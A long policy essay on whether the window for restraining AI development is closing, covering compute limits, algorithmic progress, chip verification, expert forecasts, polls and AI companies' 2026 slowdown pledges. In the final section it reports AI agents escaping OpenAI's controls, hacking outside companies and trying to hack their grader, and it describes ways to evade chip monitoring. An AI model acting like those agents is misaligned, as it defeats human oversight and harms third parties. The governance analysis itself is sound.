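Climate policy will still matter if the 1.5°C date is missed. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for each trillion tonnes. A year of emissions at today's rate therefore adds about 0.02°C whether the world is at 1.4°C or 1.6°C. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj says in Cosmos' *Three years until we reach 1.5 °C global warming, scientists warn* that "every small increase in warming matters". The Global Carbon Project also calculates carbon budgets for limits above 1.5°C.

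| Warming limit | Budget at the start of 2026 (billion tonnes) | Years at current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | 4 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 12 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 25 |

An agreement that began to cut emissions in 2032 would be too late for the first limit but could still help with the other two. Ice sheets and other parts of the climate with tipping points are an exception, because a little extra warming might start a change that nobody can stop. People could in principle bring the temperature back down by removing carbon dioxide from the air, but removal methods other than planting forests currently offset less than thirty minutes of a year's fossil emissions.

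### Fifteen ways to lose control of AI development

Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI. Climate scientists have an agreed limit, a measurable quantity that brings the world closer to it, and a known physical relationship between the two. AI researchers can measure chips, computing power and test scores, but they don't know what level of any of these is too high.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse. The institution to be built is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

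| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
| Weakening thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread across sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that operates autonomously | | |
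| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The five pathways in the first column involve knowledge or software. Police can search for hidden chips, but they can't make researchers forget a better training method. A trained model is also easy to copy. The largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments could therefore stop a dangerous model from being trained far more easily than they could contain it afterward.

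The four reversible pathways are less reassuring than they look because, according to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to someone building a dangerous model. Refusing inspections is one of those eight. A government that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but that would not undo a rival's having built a model in the meantime.

These grades are one researcher's judgement and apply to one kind of institution. Barnett acknowledges that the analysis may not apply to rules based on legal liability or on companies reporting their own safety tests, which don't depend on counting chips. Those rules may still be possible long after a compute limit stops working, though they might not stop a determined developer.

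### The cost of acting too early

Barnett concludes that there is no reliable warning sign before a point of no return, and that governments should act now instead of waiting for one. Barnett recommends five steps, none of which would halt AI development: locating existing chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, developing monitoring devices, making companies report what their models can do, and opening talks between China and the United States.

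The weakness of the indicators supports this advice up to a point. Suppose the danger is close in 5% of years. If a good warning sign appears in 90% of those years and 10% of the others, then the danger is close about 32% of the time when the sign appears. If a poor sign appears in 50% of dangerous years and 30% of safe ones, the figure is only 8%. A government that waited for the poor sign would learn almost nothing from it, because its estimate of the danger would rise only from 5% to 8%.

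But then most early action will be a response to a false alarm, so the harm done by acting on one matters. If there is an 8% chance that the danger is real, a measure that would certainly prevent a loss is worth taking if it costs up to 8% of that loss. A chip registry would cost far less than 8% of a global catastrophe, but it is less clear that a long ban would. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that broad restrictions also sacrifice the benefits of AI, which is why most proposals to limit its development plan for an eventual end. That end will be hard to choose if, as Barnett argues, no signal shows when the danger is close, because there may also be no signal that it has passed.

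Cheap measures can also backfire. Barnett wants export controls on chip-making equipment so that only a few countries can produce AI chips. But as Belfield's plan showed, a country cut off from the market has more reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, the controls will have helped create one of the fifteen pathways. The controls could still be worthwhile if they were needed for only five years and the new supply chain took twenty years to build.

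### Where the chips are

For now, the narrow supply chain for AI chips is the best reason to think the window is open. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build the lithography machines they need. New chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett therefore expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

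Most computing power is also in a few countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset, and China 15%. These shares are of limited use to an inspector, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total that is. Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

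Smuggling makes the count less certain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 H100s running at half speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, or about eight with less precise arithmetic, though the smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers. The uncertainty in the estimate is as worrying as its size, because an inspector whose count could be wrong by a factor of ten or more can't rule out a large hidden cluster.

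Researchers are also learning to train one model across several sites. Ordinary training needs chips to exchange data constantly, which is why it takes place in big buildings that satellites can see. With the newer methods, each site works mostly by itself and shares its results occasionally. Both AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by extending monitoring to smaller clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Monitoring smaller clusters would mean inspecting many more people, and a capable adversary might evade the traffic checks.

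Openly released models shorten the time available to respond. Anyone can download them, and the best are only months behind the leading closed models. If that gap persists, a dangerous capability one company reaches in January could be freely available by the end of the year. Even the Montreal Protocol, the fastest treaty in the earlier comparison, took just over two years.

### How fast a compute limit weakens

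Belfield expected the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise above 10²⁶ operations, a number that laws in California and New York also use, but the pressure now is to lower it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company has argued since June for a legal threshold of 10²⁵.

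*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Algorithmic progress would make this possible. Companies would still need computing power for experiments and for producing training data, but a rule based only on the size of the final run would not cover those uses.

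A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more, and that the amount of computing power needed for dangerous capabilities matters most. Both points are reasonable. The disclosure shows that a limit of 10²⁶ is too high to catch every frontier model, but not that a lower limit would fail.

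How long a lower limit would last depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that pace vary widely. Barnett cites a range in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a factor of about six. They put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had no tests in common, then looked at how much computing it took to reach each level.

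Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave runs below 10²² unregulated. The number of years until the dangerous model can be trained within a limit is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the required operations fall each year. If the gap is hundredfold and the requirement falls sixfold each year, that is ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

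| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Years until the model fits under the 10²⁴ ban | Years until it fits under 10²² and needs no permission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In the 5.7 years that a typical treaty takes, the computing needed would fall about 500-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 27,000-fold at the middle one. A limit set at today's number would probably be useless by the time the treaty took effect, so negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for changing it. Even that would only postpone the problem, because the limit would eventually cover computers that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well.

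The table probably makes secret projects look too easy. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a made-up example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 10% more efficient. If most progress is like this, a rate measured at the frontier exaggerates what someone with a small cluster could do. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the rate could rise if AI does more of the research.

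### Has progress sped up?

There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the pretraining loss of thirteen of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra and Denain analysed the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

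A sudden bend in a curve can have several causes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the jump was catching up, and the new rate won't last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, which makes an artefact less likely to be the whole explanation.

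Pretraining loss also leaves out a great deal, because companies go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives this as a reason not to base a limit on loss alone. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on an index that combines many tests.

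| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but a lower score than o3. A regulator who watched only the loss would have seen almost no change between GPT-4o and o3. Openly released models show a similar pattern. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that even among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models.

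Capability scores are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up around the time that companies introduced models trained to reason step by step. But one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, improved steadily throughout. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Someone who looked only at the leading model at each moment might see two accelerations of the whole field, when it could be one improvement that reached the two companies at different times.

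These disputes matter because a hundredfold safety margin lasts longer than a presidential term at threefold annual progress, but little more than a year at sixtyfold. The evidence now fits sixfold progress better than threefold, because many frontier models have turned out to need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but nobody yet knows whether 2026 began a trend or was an unusual year.

### How long verification would take to build

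An agreement also needs tools to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If each method caught a violation half the time and all six were fully independent, a violation would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping them all.

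Some methods would be ready years before others. Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers within months, but the draft by Scher and colleagues allows two to five years for developing secure chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such controls are feasible in principle, but that in practice some are more mature than others. Barnett adds that the devices must advance from demonstrations to versions that can resist an attack by a state. With only the three human methods, a cheat would escape detection one time in eight, and probably more often in practice, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach interviewees.

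We can compare these lead times with the previous table using Lenton and colleagues' urgency ratio, which divides the time a response takes by the time left. If secure chips take two to five years and a hundredfold gap closes in 2.6 years, the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.9. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it is between 0.5 and 1.2. So the chips might arrive in time, but only if development goes well or algorithms improve slowly.

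New chips don't replace old ones immediately, either. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and every chip sold from now on has a monitor. After three years, unmonitored chips would make up only an eighth of the total. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, those chips could do work that would take 216 times as much computing today (or somewhat less, if Davidson is right about small clusters), so inspectors would have to find them too. Some hardware may also remain outside the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on computing, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

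If the monitoring tools aren't ready, governments could still agree to switch off their AI chips and let rivals confirm it. That requires much less technology, but it would stop people using existing models, so few governments would accept it unless something had badly frightened them. A delay in developing the tools therefore doesn't close this window completely, but it means governments would have to give up much more for the sake of restraint.

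### Choosing warning signs in advance

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest a way to find better indicators. A group of experts chooses an event it wants warning of, such as AI that can manipulate voters on a large scale. The experts then list the advances that would have to come first and draw arrows from each one to the advances it would make possible. An advance with many arrows leading out of it is a good warning sign, because its arrival would speed up progress along several routes.

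Among Barnett's pathways, this method would probably pick out the automation of AI research, which would speed up algorithmic progress, make limits on human researchers less effective, and help developers build more dangerous models. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. A warning sign that experts agree on today may therefore be impossible to measure by the time they need it.

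The experts' map could also be wrong. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's data, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The method makes people write down their expectations so that others can check them later, but it is less useful if companies keep the measurements secret. Anthropic must have known for months that models near the frontier were using less than 10²⁶ operations, but outsiders found out only in December. Governments would have learned this sooner, at little cost, if reporting had been mandatory.

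A measurement can also become less reliable once a rule depends on it. Kaplan warns that companies could make a model's pretraining loss look worse without making the finished product less capable. Customers don't buy pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Progress on a broad set of tests would be harder to hide, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

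Finally, the sign has to appear early enough for governments to respond. If an institution takes four years to build and algorithms improve sixfold a year, governments must start building it while a dangerous model still needs about 1,300 times as much computing as the planned limit allows. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the figure is 81 times. In either case, sceptics could correctly point out that nobody has built such a model and that nobody could do so under the proposed limit.

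## Expert surveys, forecasts and public opinion

Researchers have asked experts what they expect from AI because no measurement shows when people might lose control of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

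The experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

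| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five were still above 10% and none was below 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these numbers into an overall chance of catastrophe. Eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but they overlap.

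The threshold for a catastrophe is also low. Single hurricanes have done more than $100 billion of damage, and a million deaths is about 1/800 of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that used the higher threshold produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Who answered probably explains some of the remaining gap. Only a fifth of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track took part, and worried experts may have been more willing to respond. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than forecasters with good track records.

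Saeri and colleagues conclude that the window for avoiding catastrophe "remains open but is narrowing". This is their own judgement, since they did not ask the experts about a window. Many of the experts are also named as authors and so put their names to the conclusion, but nobody counted how many agreed with it. The survey gives some support to "open", because the experts expected modest measures to cut the largest risks by about half. It can't support "narrowing", which would require repeating the survey and finding that experts expected the same measures to achieve less. The experts also did not say which measures would work, so one may have imagined a chip registry and another stricter liability laws.

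### What AI researchers say about automating their own work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or regulate it. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

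These percentages describe the participants, not the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through personal contacts or through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. The disagreements are more informative than the percentages. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen recent progress firsthand, but sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

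The researchers were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One former company researcher thought early limits could block useful work, but late ones would be "useless when you actually need them". This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Almost everyone favoured transparency, such as making companies report how far they have automated their research. That would matter most if companies kept their best research models to themselves, as half of the 20 people with a clear view expected. (The paper's abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, so the count seems to depend on how someone classifies the answers.)

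### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts made in November 2026 differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting group AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised not to see a system close to that level by the end of 2028.

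In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier this year, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away. The forecast changed largely because of progress in mathematics, where AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because companies care much more about whether a new method works than why it works.

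Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, is more alarmed. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the slowest progress of the group. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and that his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

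An institution that takes five years to build and starts today would be ready in December 2031.

| Forecaster | Would the institution be ready before the AI? |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably about four years late |
| Mowshowitz | Probably about three years late |
| Christiano | 13% chance of being in time, if the risk stays at one in three each year |
| Patel | Probably one or two years late |
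| Erdil | 50–80% chance of being in time |

Erdil gives a 20% chance before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040, so the chance by the end of 2031 must be between the two, if both milestones are treated as roughly the same. Even on the slowest of these forecasts, an institution that takes five years to build has at least a 20% chance of arriving too late.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Erdil doubts that better AI will keep speeding up research for long if the supply of chips and data stays fixed. Experts surveyed in 2012–13 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. If the gap were close to thirty years, governments could wait until high-level machine intelligence arrived and still have time to build an inspectorate. Lifland and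 colleagues think the gap could be a matter of months.

The arrival of a powerful system is not necessarily the point of no return. Mowshowitz lists the two separately, and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. Governments could also delay these dates by slowing AI development. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is two years away at today's pace, and a temporary agreement begins to slow progress in six months. The agreement would have to cut progress to a third of its present pace to leave time for an institution that takes five years to build. That is a severe restriction, but governments that want such an institution would probably need a quick agreement of this kind first.

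### How much the forecasts move

These forecasts are less stable than their dates suggest. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The large revision to 2027 came three months later. Erdil has also changed his forecast. His earlier interview with Patel had a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", where AGI means AI as generally capable as a person.

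The main cause of the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4%. The same group had previously overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed predicted in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

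Agreement among the forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. Patel and Mowshowitz discuss the METR estimate too, so a mistake in it would affect several forecasts at once.

The November revision makes little difference to an institution that takes five years to build, because such an institution would probably have been too late on the August forecast too. The revision matters more for one that takes two years. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so an agency started that month would have had slightly better than even odds of being ready in time. The same agency would probably be late on the November forecast.

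### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked whether AI was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 64% said too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

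This suggests that many Americans would give up some of their country's lead for more control, the opposite of President Trump's position, although the pollsters had people rate each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Someone can want AI under human control and still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or to paying more for a service that a slowdown makes scarce. People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

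Support for new global institutions can be broad when the question is general. In a 2017 survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, about seven in ten people across eight countries thought a new global body with the power to enforce its decisions might be needed to deal with global risks. Nearly six in ten would have let their country give up some sovereignty for it. That result depends heavily on the word "some", because respondents could each imagine giving up whatever they valued least.

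Politicians have little reason yet to compete for these voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party were almost evenly split between the two. The poll is decent evidence that an American government could slow AI without a public backlash, but much weaker evidence that voters would punish a government that didn't.

### Earlier deadlines

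People have warned of a last chance before. In his 1960 lecture *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said the nuclear powers could either accept limits on their weapons, starting with a test ban, or face a faster arms race that other countries would join. He called the second course "a certainty of disaster" and predicted that it would give China and several other states bombs within six years, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten.

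Snow predicted what engineers could do much better than what governments would do with the technology. He was right about China, which tested a bomb in less than four years, and he said in the lecture that well-informed people always overestimate how long this takes. But no other country joined the nuclear powers by 1966, and no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945.

It is unclear whether Snow's warning helped to prevent the disaster. After the test ban of 1963, Snow could say that the superpowers had partly taken the safer course, but the arms race continued, so most of the conditions for the disaster were still in place. Luck also helped to prevent it. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded.

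The decade without an explosion is strong evidence against Snow's certainty but only weak evidence against a serious risk. Suppose someone in 1960 had thought the chance of an explosion within ten years was equally likely to be 95% or 10%. Ten years without one would have cut the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 5%. If the two figures had been 30% and 10%, the probability of the higher one would have fallen only to 44%.

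Survivorship bias does little to distort this test. If one bomb had exploded by accident in 1965, most people would have survived and could have seen that Snow was right. The problem is much worse for a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose one theory gave an 80% chance of such a disaster between 1960 and now, and another gave 20%. Survival would normally count four to one in favour of the second theory. But anybody able to do the calculation must have survived, whichever theory is true, and philosophers disagree about how much evidence their survival provides. A clean record is therefore more reassuring about nuclear accidents than about human extinction.

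Climate deadlines have failed differently. In 1989 Noel Brown, a senior UN environment official, said that governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. In 2007 Rajendra Pachauri, then head of the UN's climate panel, said that action after 2012 would be too late. Emissions were higher at each deadline than when the warning was given, so the warnings can't be credited with preventing anything. "Too late" was roughly right for the 1.5°C limit but not for 2°C, because emissions could fall to zero in a straight line over the next 49 years and still stay within the Global Carbon Project's 2°C budget.

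Critics who list failed deadlines tend to leave out the accurate ones. For example, Bush and Conant's 1944 estimate of how soon another country could build an atomic bomb was off by only about a year, and people don't remember it as a failed prediction. A fair test would collect deadlines before their outcomes were known, and separate predictions about what a technology can do from predictions about the resulting harm.

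Current AI forecasts will also be hard to grade if someone slows AI progress on purpose. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they published the forecast partly to persuade people to slow it. If companies or governments do slow down and the system doesn't appear, the forecasters will say the warning worked and their critics will say there was never any danger. Both sides could check predictions about the months before any slowdown.

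## AI companies' attempts to slow down together

In 2026, the heads of four leading AI developers called for a slowdown. Their actions since then test whether competitors can restrain themselves without government enforcement. Barrett's treaty model suggests they will find this hard.

### An attack and an appeal

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), the alarm began at OpenAI, where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) started escaping the company's controls in May and were hacking other companies by July. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident at the end of July, and in August people learned that it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

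Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives an account similar to that of Yudkowsky and colleagues, who campaign against superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

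Employees made the first collective move with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 staff of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control its results. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

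John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Players in a stag hunt need this kind of confidence in one another. After July, an OpenAI researcher who privately wanted a slowdown could see that senior people at rival companies were at least willing to prepare for one. But signing required little, and most signatories don't decide when their company trains its next model.

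Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei had seen little sense in the pause proposed by others in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

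*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

### The three steps

In Amodei's first step, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with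 authoritarian ones.

A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. The first step could make the second easier, because a company that promises to slow down needs some way to prove to its rivals that it has.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's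 adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic acted fairly quickly on its own promise. On 18 September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

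The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So within a month of the announcement, the evaluators had publicly disagreed with the company hosting them on a question that outsiders could not have judged.

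The second report shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger. But the evaluators also need to reassure those developers, and a competitor who doubts that Anthropic is showing restraint must take METR's word for it. It helps that METR negotiated the right to say where it had relied on redacted material.

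Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in a company they assess nor depend on it financially. Accenture earns much of its income by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in finding that AI is safe. Anthropic admits that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. The danger of relying on warnings alone became clear on the day of the accord. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before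 the company's models began hacking outsiders. An embedded evaluator might have made those warnings public, but the executives could still have ignored them.

### The waiting period

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, which is the newest idea, a company that trained a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

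As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days each time it trains a model that advances the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

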